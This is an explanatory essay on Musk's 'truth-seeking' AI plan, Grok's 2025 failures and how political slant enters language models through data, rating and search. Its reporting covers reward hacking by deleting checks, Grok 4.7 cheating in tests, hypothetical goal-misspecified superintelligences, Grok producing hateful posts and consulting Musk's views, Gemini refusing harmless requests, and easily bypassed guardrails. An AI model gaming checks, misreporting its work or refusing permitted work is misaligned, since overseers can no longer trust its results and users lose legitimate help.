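An AI rewarded for acting curious may still learn a different aim. Alexander imagines one that discovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test. It may have learned to want to know, as completely as possible, where every atom in the solar system is. Once it is powerful enough, the surest way to achieve that is to destroy the solar system, because there would be nothing left to track. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and might forbid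 people to have children because new people would make the world harder to know.

Alexander grants that other companies also struggle to give an AI an exact aim, but he thinks curiosity makes the problem worse. An AI that follows orders is useful in an office today, so companies get years of practice with weaker models before they build a dangerous one. Developers could also ask an obedient AI to help with safety research, whereas a curious one might prefer to study insects. And if developers tried to make an AI curious and got the aim slightly wrong, the result could be especially unpleasant, because many similar aims involve experiments on people.

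Alexander objects that Musk would still be deciding the AI's goal. The practical problem is that Musk could not reverse this decision, because nobody could stop an AI that put curiosity first. If he instead built an AI that followed his orders, he could order it to be curious, and say "Stop!" if it began to dissect people.

Musk might answer that nobody will be able to give orders to a mind far smarter than all of humanity. If he is right, Alexander's emergency stop would fail just when people needed it, and the goal the AI started with would matter more than anything. But it would then be more important to get that goal right the first time, and Musk's defense of his plan, that it is better than not trying, gives little reason to expect that it would.

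In 2023, Alexander found little evidence that an AI's values flip into their opposite. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to be anti-Nazi, and as far as he could tell, it was. When asked to say good things about a series of historical figures, it complied until it came to Hitler, then refused. Anthropic's finding in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat went on to misbehave in other, more serious ways gives Musk's worry a little more support. But making an AI curious wouldn't protect against flipping. Alexander points out that if aims really can flip, a maximally curious AI could become a maximally incurious one that prefers boring moon dust to cities full of interesting people.

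### Would knowing all the facts supply good aims?

The talk of interesting planets reflects a more philosophical hope that a mind which understood enough of the truth would want the right things. If so, nobody would have to choose its morality, because it would work morality out for itself.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic reason for doubt in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality go from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. Suppose that a boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, that the tenants will die by morning, and that a repair costs $200. Most people conclude that the landlord ought to pay for the repair. But that conclusion needs a further premise, that the tenants' lives matter more than $200. The premise is so obvious that nobody states it, but no knowledge of boilers or chemistry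 would reveal it. An AI that lacked the premise could know everything about the leak and still be indifferent to it.

Bostrom applied a related idea to machines. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are independent, so more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. His best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. It would study physics, economics and human psychology carefully, because all of them would help it make paperclips.

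The thesis covers only what is possible, so a developer who trains an AI on billions of pages of human writing might still get humane aims more often than paperclip aims. But those humane aims would come from the training, and Musk could not rely on intelligence or knowledge alone to produce them.

Accurate beliefs are useful for nearly every goal. A doctor and a poisoner both need to know the lethal dose. Musk said that an AI must be extremely truth-seeking to discover new physics, because a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi scientists discovered new physics too, and people wouldn't want those scientists to grow more and more powerful. Musk replied that a scientist trapped in a system need not believe in it, and cited the German rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said had only wanted to go to the moon. "But then he helped them, right?" Patel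 asked. Musk's example supports Patel's objection, because von Braun's accurate knowledge of rockets made him valuable to the Nazis and did nothing to restrain how they used the rockets.

Moral realists reply that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, much as 17 is a prime number whatever anyone thinks. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for instance, argued that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even someone who doesn't care about it. If there are moral truths, an AI that pursued all truths would presumably discover them, including "ought" statements, so Hume's gap would be less of an obstacle.

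The history of slavery makes this somewhat plausible. Alexander describes how people who accepted slavery but held mostly good principles noticed the contradiction and gave slavery up. He dreams of a superintelligent moral reasoner that could continue this process and move beyond the values of any company in 2023. But he would start it with good moral principles, because the people who rejected slavery had such principles to reason from.

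The usual reply to moral realists is that people can know a moral truth without being motivated to act on it. An anthropologist can learn exactly what a religion forbids without following any of its rules. Similarly, an AI whose final goal was to discover truths could establish that cruelty is wrong without becoming motivated to avoid it.

Some philosophers, called motivational internalists, deny that this is possible. They think anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive to avoid it, so the AI in the example has only learned to repeat the words. Bostrom answered that an AI could still harm people even if internalists are right, because it might be superb at prediction and planning while lacking whatever real moral understanding requires.

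As a safety plan, the realist version works only if moral truths exist, the AI finds them, and finding them changes what it does. Philosophers disagree about the first and third conditions. Even if all three held, Musk's conclusion wouldn't automatically follow. If the true morality is to produce as much happiness as possible, a superintelligence that acted on it might decide that the resources people use would support far more happiness in some other kind of mind.

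### Accuracy is a more modest aim

Most of Musk's critics want an AI that gives accurate, well-supported answers, and none of these objections counts against one. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the problem Musk complains about is real. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that companies such as OpenAI work hard to keep their AIs from offending users, which creates "mealy-mouthed" systems that avoid controversial topics and may give biased answers. They deny only that fixing this would have much effect on what a superintelligence later pursued.

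Musk thinks truth-seeking and safety are connected. He told Patel that an AI forced to say things it does not believe could "go insane and do terrible things", and offered the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a warning. The ship's computer, HAL, has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and also to keep them from learning about it. In Musk's reading, HAL concludes that it must bring them there dead. On this reading, the fault lies with the people who gave HAL incompatible instructions, and the lesson is that people should not make an AI lie.

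Patel accepted the moral but thought that politics was a small part of the problem. Developers now train models largely by rewarding them for solving puzzles that a program can check, and a model can earn the reward by deleting the check. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed engine will not run. Patel answered that an AI could be right about the physics and still lie to people about what it had done. Success in finding the truth therefore does not guarantee honesty. Musk proposed building what he calls debuggers, tools that trace a mistake or a deception to its origin inside the model, and he credited Anthropic with good work on them.

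SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, defines truth-seeking in its share prospectus, *S-1/A* (2026), as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", based on evidence, logic, data and reasoning from first principles. The company adds that it wants to explain what the universe appears to be doing as accurately as current knowledge allows. The relentless pursuit of truth sounds like a final goal, whereas customers can check whether an explanation is accurate. So far, the evidence from Grok is only about accuracy.

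### Grok in 2025

Grok answers questions in its own app and replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when users tag it. Its developer, xAI, changed its instructions repeatedly in 2025. In February, an xAI employee edited the system prompt to make Grok ignore sources that called Musk or Donald Trump spreaders of misinformation. xAI said nobody had authorised the edit and reversed it as contrary to its mission, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. After another unauthorised edit on May 14, Grok began to bring up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI then tightened its review of changes and published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reported.

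The next change was deliberate. Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media", although NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that the answer was correct. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI updated Grok's public instructions (Czopek, 2025). xAI had previously warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Now it told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, according to Fortune (2025). It also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

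The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that when The New York Times asked about political violence again, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. Grok's instructions had changed in those few weeks, but the evidence about violence had not. A developer that cares about accuracy should worry when a change in instructions reverses its model's answer to a factual question.

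On Tuesday, July 8, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video-game character. It accused a woman of celebrating the deaths of white children in a flood and drew attention to the Jewish surname on an account it had wrongly linked to her. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the supposed problem, it named Hitler. It answered criticism with "truth ain't always comfy". NPR reports that Turkey blocked some access to Grok and that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims on Tuesday, and Grok stopped writing public replies. In a Wednesday statement quoted by CBS News, the company said it "is training only truth-seeking".

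### Why the posts happened

One account of the cause, given in many reports and by Yudkowsky and Soares, is that the instruction about politically incorrect claims was to blame. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. On this account, Grok followed the invitation to be politically incorrect but ignored the condition that the claims be well substantiated.

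xAI's account is different. In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said it intended Grok to give "helpful and truthful responses" and blamed a change to code outside the language model. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the change went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours.

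To find out which instructions caused the harm, xAI removed lines from the prompt and watched how the replies changed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted its findings. The harmful lines included the statement "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructions to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, to reply like a human and to keep the exchange engaging. Together they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values, so it responded to a thread full of hate speech with more hate speech.

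The timing fits xAI's account, since the faulty update went live only hours before the worst posts. The prompt for Grok 4, the new model xAI launched that week, also supports it. That prompt still contained the better-known instruction about well-substantiated claims, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. If that instruction were enough to cause the MechaHitler posts, Grok 4 should have produced similar ones. This is only modest evidence, because Grok 4 was a different model. Outsiders also had trouble checking xAI's account. Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear in xAI's published prompt history.

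On either account, the model did something that the people who wrote its instructions hadn't asked for. If Hall is right, it ignored half of a sentence in the instructions. If xAI is right, the problem came from a hostile audience combined with three lines that would sound harmless to a human employee, who would normally understand that matching the tone of a conversation doesn't extend to praising Hitler.

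### The model that looked up its owner's opinions

A few days later, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before it answered a controversial question. Willison, in *Grok* (2025), asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote that his views might "guide the answer", and replied "Israel". Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison with a table, despite the one-word limit.

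He read the system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk. He guessed that Grok had identified xAI as its maker from the prompt, connected xAI to its owner, Musk, and so looked him up when a user asked for its opinion. On July 15, xAI gave nearly the same explanation, saying that the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said to align itself with the company. In another fault, Grok 4 responded to a question about its surname by searching the internet, finding jokes about the previous week and answering "MechaHitler".

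xAI dealt with both problems by adding sentences to the prompt. Grok's answers now had to come from its "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about its own identity, another line told it not to trust what other people had written about it on the web, as Willison reported. The fixes took days, which suits LeCun's picture of engineers who correct faults as they appear. But they were patches for particular symptoms. Landymore lists later episodes in which Grok praised Musk, or put him first, to a suspicious degree.

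Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It site that Musk's plan misfired for the most basic reason they had given, that "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI". Grok's searches for Musk's opinions are better evidence for this than the MechaHitler posts. Grok wrote those posts after it was given a bad prompt, which shows that its instructions worked. But nobody at xAI says the company told Grok to consult Musk. Training had produced a model that looked for its owner's views when it had none of its own.

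Still, neither episode is much evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Grok in 2025 was a chatbot, and there is no sign that discovering the truth was its final goal, so nothing it did could test whether a curious superintelligence would spare people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that how a company trains an early AI to talk has little bearing on what a mature one will pursue. If they are right, Grok's behavior in these episodes also has little bearing on that question. The episodes do support the narrower claim that calling a model truth-seeking and instructing it to seek the truth are not enough to make it do so.

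### Rewriting the training data

Musk concluded that system prompts could not fix the real problem, which he attributed to Grok's training data. In a July 13 post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that the internet contained a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller one of right-wing nonsense, because "The right doesn't write very much!"

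Musk had already announced a planned fix in June. A new version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain the model on the corrected text. Musk asked X users to submit "divisive facts", by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true, as The Decoder reported.

Removing errors from training data is fine, but somebody has to recognise them. If a model judges any statement correctly 95% of the time and filters a million statements, 5% of which are false, it deletes 47,500 of the 50,000 false statements. It also misjudges 5% of the 950,000 true statements, and so deletes another 47,500. The share of false statements falls from 5% to about 0.3%, but half of the statements the model deleted were true.

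That may be acceptable if the mistakes are random. But if the model tends to misjudge statements that embarrass one political party, the corrected text will leave out more of the facts that embarrass that party, and the next Grok will learn from that text. Musk's own judgements about errors are a reason for concern, since the answer on political violence that he objected to was correct. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt the plan. They argue on the If Anyone Builds It site that cleaner data may change what a model knows, but training an AI to seek the truth does not make it robustly care about truth.

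Some of Musk's corrections had little to do with errors. According to WUSF (2025), when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates, which is his own view. How a person ranks such dangers depends on what they value. Musk's control over Grok's answers was also far from complete. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reported that by July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions in a New York Times test but to the left on about a third.

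### What the company says and does now

xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and truth-seeking remains central to how it presents Grok. In its prospectus, SpaceX told investors that direct access to posts on X improves Grok's truth-seeking, because the posts supply current knowledge and diverse viewpoints. They probably do help with breaking news. But by xAI's own account, Grok's readiness to follow extremist posts on X was what went wrong in July 2025.

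Grok has moved towards office work. When Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking", while the company promoted it mainly as a tool for coding and carrying out tasks (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). This partly answers Alexander, who could not see how a curious AI would help with office work and feared that its developer would get little practice. SpaceXAI is getting that practice with a model that does what customers ask. Its later model, Grok 4.7, cheated in about half of Gray Swan's test runs, so accuracy and honesty still need work. In October, Musk said that the company's agent, Grok Bot, would also use outside models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and choose "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, 2026).

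Musk has also become less reluctant to give Grok values. At a staff meeting in August 2026, he told SpaceX employees that the company would train Grok on their work and communications, and that they should think of themselves as its parents. He considered it good that the model would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). He said he wanted future AI systems to have values aligned with those of humans. In 2023, he had objected to programming morality into an AI because somebody would have to decide whose morality it was, and training Grok on the beliefs of SpaceX's staff is one way of making that decision.

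## How political leanings get into a language model

Training Grok on the beliefs of SpaceX's staff would be an unusually open way to give a model its makers' values. Most values enter a model through routine decisions that few people would call political, such as which websites to copy, what to tell the people who rate answers, and which questions to refuse. A model can also pick up a slant from a stage of development that its developer leaves alone, because other people's decisions then determine what it learns. Telling developers to stop interfering, as people who dislike the results often do, therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral model.

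### Which documents the model learns from

A model that predicts text well has to reproduce the proportions in that text. Suppose two thirds of the documents that take a view on rent control favour it. A well-trained model that continues a similar document will favour rent control about two thirds of the time. Whether or not they are right, people who write a lot therefore influence the model more than people who write little.

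*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the proportions of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents in the public training data of three models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). Two language models labelled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each collection. Nearly 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics.

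| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
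| OLMo 3 preference data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

These numbers partly support Musk's complaint that the right doesn't write very much, but not his talk of a mountain of nonsense, since a left-leaning document can be accurate. The real imbalance may also be larger than the table shows, because on a test set of news articles the labelling models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

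Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents with the models' answers. They asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, using 72 versions of each statement and sampling 30 answers to each version. For eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, they also scored the documents as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. With 300 documents for a policy and 100 against, the score is 0.5. Across the eight issues, the correlation between the documents' scores and the models' was 0.88. Most of the models already showed these stances after pretraining, before they were trained to answer questions. These results are what one would expect from a system that learns by predicting text, but eight issues and three models are a small sample, and proving that the documents cause the stances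 would require retraining a model on altered data.

A developer could try to balance the training data. In the Dolma sample, that would mean deleting about 7,900 of the 18,200 left-leaning documents, or 44% of them. The developer would also have to decide that equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents are the right target, and that the labelling models' midpoint is the right one. A document in favour of public health insurance might look left-leaning in Texas and unremarkable in Norway.

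Leaving the data unfiltered also gives influence to anyone who wants to flood it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into language models' training data rather than to reach human readers. TildeOpen's developers filter out Russian state propaganda because they think it would teach the model one-sided content, including justifications of Russia's war. Filtering requires them to decide what counts as propaganda, but without it, the network's operators would determine how much of their content the model is trained on.

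Ordinary state media have a similar effect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that, among state-media pages in English collections of web text, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that commercial models answered more positively about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. They trace this kind of difference to government control of the media that the models learn from. It can arise even if the companies that built the models have no opinion about China.

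### Example answers

After pretraining, the developer collects example answers for the model to imitate. Suppose the question is whether rich people should pay more tax. One writer sets out the arguments on each side, another says yes and explains why, and a third politely declines to give an opinion. The developer has to choose which of these is a good answer, and the model will follow that example on thousands of questions that no writer saw. Many developers now use answers written by another language model, and the model they are training then picks up some of the other model's habits too.

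In OLMo 3's example answers, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by more than six to one, a much bigger imbalance than in its pretraining data. But documents with either leaning make up a smaller share of the example answers than of the pretraining data, and Ceron and colleagues found that the stances from pretraining persisted through the later stages of training. So the example answers probably did not create OLMo's leanings, though they may have strengthened them.

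A company could add nothing after pretraining and release the model as it is. LeCun more or less favours this. When Lex Fridman asked him on his podcast whether companies should do as little fine-tuning as possible and let other people adapt the model, LeCun answered "Basically". This would give users more choice, but anyone who used the model without adapting it would get the slant of its training documents. Such a model also follows the style of its prompt, so a question written like an angry forum post may well get a reply in the same tone.

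### How ratings become behaviour

The developer next asks raters to compare answers and trains a reward model to predict their choices. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about rent control. Sixty prefer answer A, which is mildly in favour, and 40 prefer answer B, which is mildly against. The reward model gives the answers scores, r_A and r_B, and the developer adjusts these scores so that the following formula fits the ratings:

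P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. A probability of 0.6 requires a difference equal to the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, which is about 0.405.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. The training aims for the highest possible average score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. If the training works perfectly, the model gives each answer y in proportion to

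p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here p0(y) is the probability of the answer before this step. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point, even when moving further would raise the score.

If the two answers are equally likely before training, the odds of A against B after training are exp(0.405/β), or 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so A appears 60% of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so A appears about 98% of the time. Users then see B only about 2% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred it.

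The result also depends heavily on who the raters are. If the developer hires a slightly different group, in which 40 prefer A and 60 prefer B, B appears 98% of the time with β = 0.1. A small β can also make the ratings outweigh what the model learned in pretraining. If A had a 20% chance after pretraining, the original ratings raise it to 27% with β = 1 and to 94% with β = 0.1.

No setting of β is neutral. A very large β preserves the proportions of the pretraining documents, whatever they were. A very small one makes the model nearly always give the answer that most raters prefer. In this example, β = 1 reproduces the raters' split, but only because the two answers started out equal. That split has no special authority either, because the people a company hires to rate answers may differ from its users in age, country and politics.

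The raters' instructions also matter. If a company tells them to mark down anything that might upset a reader, a blunt answer about immigration will score lower than a vague one, even when the raters agree with the blunt one. The reward model is also trained only on which answers raters chose, not their reasons. If raters prefer answers that are better organised, and well-organised answers in the data also tend to favour rent control, the training may reward both the organisation and the opinion.

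### Principles, system prompts and refusals

Some developers write down principles and have a language model, instead of human raters, compare answers by them. The mathematics is the same. Written principles have the advantage that outsiders can read and criticise them, if the company publishes them. But with a rule such as "give both sides of controversial questions", someone still has to decide which questions are controversial and how many sides they have. Most people would apply the rule to the minimum wage and not to the shape of the Earth, but in some places people would disagree about whether to apply it to evolution or the safety of vaccines. Without written principles, each rater decides these cases privately.

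The system prompt is the easiest stage to change, and xAI's edits in 2025 showed how quickly new instructions can reverse a model's answer. A model with an empty system prompt still has the tendencies it learned in training.

Rules about which questions a model refuses to answer can give it a political leaning. Fridman complained to LeCun that Google's Gemini had refused to discuss or depict the Tiananmen Square protests, which the Chinese government censors heavily. Refusing to describe a massacre suits the government that carried it out, even though the refusal can look neutral because the model takes no position.

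Vague answers can have the same fault. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) reports that when a user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini replied that it was "difficult to say definitively". This is false balance, presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence is not equal. Gemini later answered instead that Stalin was directly responsible for millions of deaths.

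A model with no refusal rules would answer every request, including one for a fabricated scandal about a candidate, so hardly any company offers one to the public. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that most had guardrails against taking political positions, but that users could easily get round them. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 were the exceptions. If a rule stops only inexperienced users, the same model gives different political answers to people with different skills.

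### Which websites the model cites

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a model can also pick up a slant after training. In September 2026, two analysts at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit in Politico Magazine of how often chatbots cite "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local news. According to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), they chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that those sites had recently covered. Of the 168 answers, 24 from each chatbot, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites.

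| Chatbot | Share of answers that cited a pink slime site | Number out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

Only one of the 168 answers noted that the source was partisan. The analysts chose subjects that the sites had covered, so a voter asking an ordinary question would probably encounter those sites less often. The order in the middle of the table also means little, because there were so few questions that a single answer separates Gemini from Meta AI.

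The chatbots cited the left-leaning sites in 36.3% of their answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts thought this might have more to do with how often the sites publish than with bias in the chatbots, because the left-leaning ones post far more. If so, the slant comes from treating every available page alike, which favors the sites that publish the most, and nobody at the AI companies chose it.

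NPR found something similar a month later. In its test, ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 answers about competitive House races, roughly half of the total (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026). Asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which has published 16 stories, all about McCann. NPR could not find out who runs the sites. Google's products avoided promoting them (Huo, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, 2026), so a developer can evidently do something about the problem.

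Publishers also affect a model's political leanings by deciding whether to give AI systems access to their content. Miyazaki and Hall tested five models from three companies on voting advice in Japan. All five recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although there were other left-leaning parties. The researchers attribute this to the party's unusually open website, at a time when major Japanese news outlets were blocking AI access. Newspapers may have good commercial reasons to block AI companies, but models then rely more on parties and campaigners that allow access.

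A model can cite a bad source without repeating its claims. Four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times in 35% of their answers on foreign policy, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). But in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda. They did surprisingly well* (2026), chatbots mostly did well on 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The AI summaries above search results were less reliable in some products.

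A company could avoid the problem by turning web search off, but its model would have no information about this year's candidates. It could instead keep a list of trusted outlets, but that would annoy people who distrust those outlets. Conservative critics quoted by Fox News already say that chatbots rely too much on left-wing media.

### Gemini's historical pictures

Google made the best-known attempt to correct a slant, and it went badly. In February 2024, Google added image generation to the Gemini app. Large image collections often contain mostly white people, and most of their pictures of doctors may show men. A system trained on such a collection without any correction would draw a man nearly every time someone asked for a doctor.

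Google therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably don't want to see people of only one ethnicity. That seems reasonable when the request doesn't specify ethnicity, but Google still had to choose a target. It could have aimed for the actual mix of people in a profession, the mix in the world's population or an even split, and each would have produced different pictures.

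But the tuning also affected requests that already implied the race or sex of the people shown. Gemini drew a female pope, black Founding Fathers and a dark-skinned soldier in Hitler's army. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the tuning had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. NPR reported that it often did not produce pictures of white people when asked, and that conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias. About three weeks after the launch, Google paused Gemini's pictures of people. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of the responses had "shown bias" and were completely unacceptable.

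Google applied a rule meant for open requests to historical ones and evidently did not test enough historical requests before the launch. The resulting picture of a black George Washington was inaccurate whatever one's view of diversity, whereas how many women should appear in pictures of doctors is partly a question of values, on which reasonable people differ. Google could have fixed the historical pictures without going back to a system that draws only male doctors, so the episode does not prove that correcting for bias is a mistake, although people often cite it as proof.

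### Whether models share their creators' ideology

If so many decisions shape a model, models from different developers should differ in recognisable ways. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), using 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They used descriptions of 3,991 politically relevant people, in whichever of Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish each model supported. They avoided political questionnaires because models answer them inconsistently and users rarely ask such questions.

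In the test, the researchers first asked a model to describe a person, with a prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Claude rated its description of Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets, as neutral. The researchers also gave each person tags for political positions, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. They could then average a model's ratings over everyone who shared one of the 61 tags.

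The largest pattern in these averages ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish were on the progressive side, and answers in the other three languages were on the conservative side. Ratings also varied with the developer's country, with Western models giving higher ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models did in Chinese, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both the language and the developer differ in that comparison, it shows their combined effect. Chinese companies are also subject to their government's content law, whatever their engineers believe.

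Models from the same country also differed. Among the American ones, Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive values most strongly and xAI's Grok least strongly, with Grok more appreciative of national sovereignty and self-reliance. Among the Chinese ones, Alibaba's model was friendlier to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's was friendlier to China and Russia. Teuken, a European model explicitly designed to reflect European values, stood out as progressive when it answered in French or Spanish.

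The paper's title claims more than the test can show. Buyl and colleagues did not measure creators' beliefs, and they say they did not try to identify causes, because most companies publish too little about how they build their models. A difference between a Russian model and an American one could come from the documents, the raters or a deliberate instruction. Having each model judge its own writing is another weakness, because a model that treats glowing praise of a general as neutral will label its own praise neutral. The models also date from 2024, so the rankings are a poor guide to those companies' current products. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could add up because so many people will use these systems.

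### Customers or engineers

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman suggested to LeCun that most people in technology lean left and that Gemini had made their politics obvious. LeCun disagreed, saying that the cause was the politics of a company's customers, not its engineers. He said a big company "cannot afford to offend too many people", so it makes its product safe and can easily overdo it. He agreed with Marc Andreessen that large companies also fear lawsuits and congressional investigations.

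The Gemini episode fits this explanation fairly well. Raghavan said Google tuned the feature to please users around the world, and Google paused it soon after other users took offence. But companies seldom announce that their staff's politics shaped a product, and a team with more conservatives might have thought to test a request for a picture of George Washington before the launch.

The creators' ideology study also partly supports LeCun. The critics in the Fox News report point out that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have deep ties to the Democratic Party, while Musk, a Trump ally, controls xAI's Grok. But Buyl and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to xAI's than to Google's, which is not what we would expect if those loyalties determined the models' leanings. The researchers also suggest that the models of Alibaba and Baidu, both large Chinese technology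 companies, differ because Alibaba wants to compete abroad while Baidu serves the Chinese market.

Grok since 2025 is the clearest case against LeCun. Musk promised to fix its answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and the new answer was his own view. The change seems to reflect the owner's politics, which LeCun leaves out by considering only customers and engineers. Brookings also found that Grok was the only chatbot it tested that changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. The stability of the others suggests that companies don't simply follow whoever is in power. It is still compatible with LeCun's view, since their customers around the world didn't change their minds when the American government changed.

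A slant that comes from the training documents can arise without any influence from customers or engineers. Pythia is a research model with no mass market to protect, yet its training collection is the most politically lopsided of the four pretraining collections that Ceron and colleagues examined. LeCun's argument explains why companies leave such a slant in place better than it explains where the slant comes from. Few users notice a mild slant in a paragraph about welfare, and those who do can seldom prove it, whereas Google's correction produced pictures that anyone could see were wrong.

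## Is neutrality itself a value choice?

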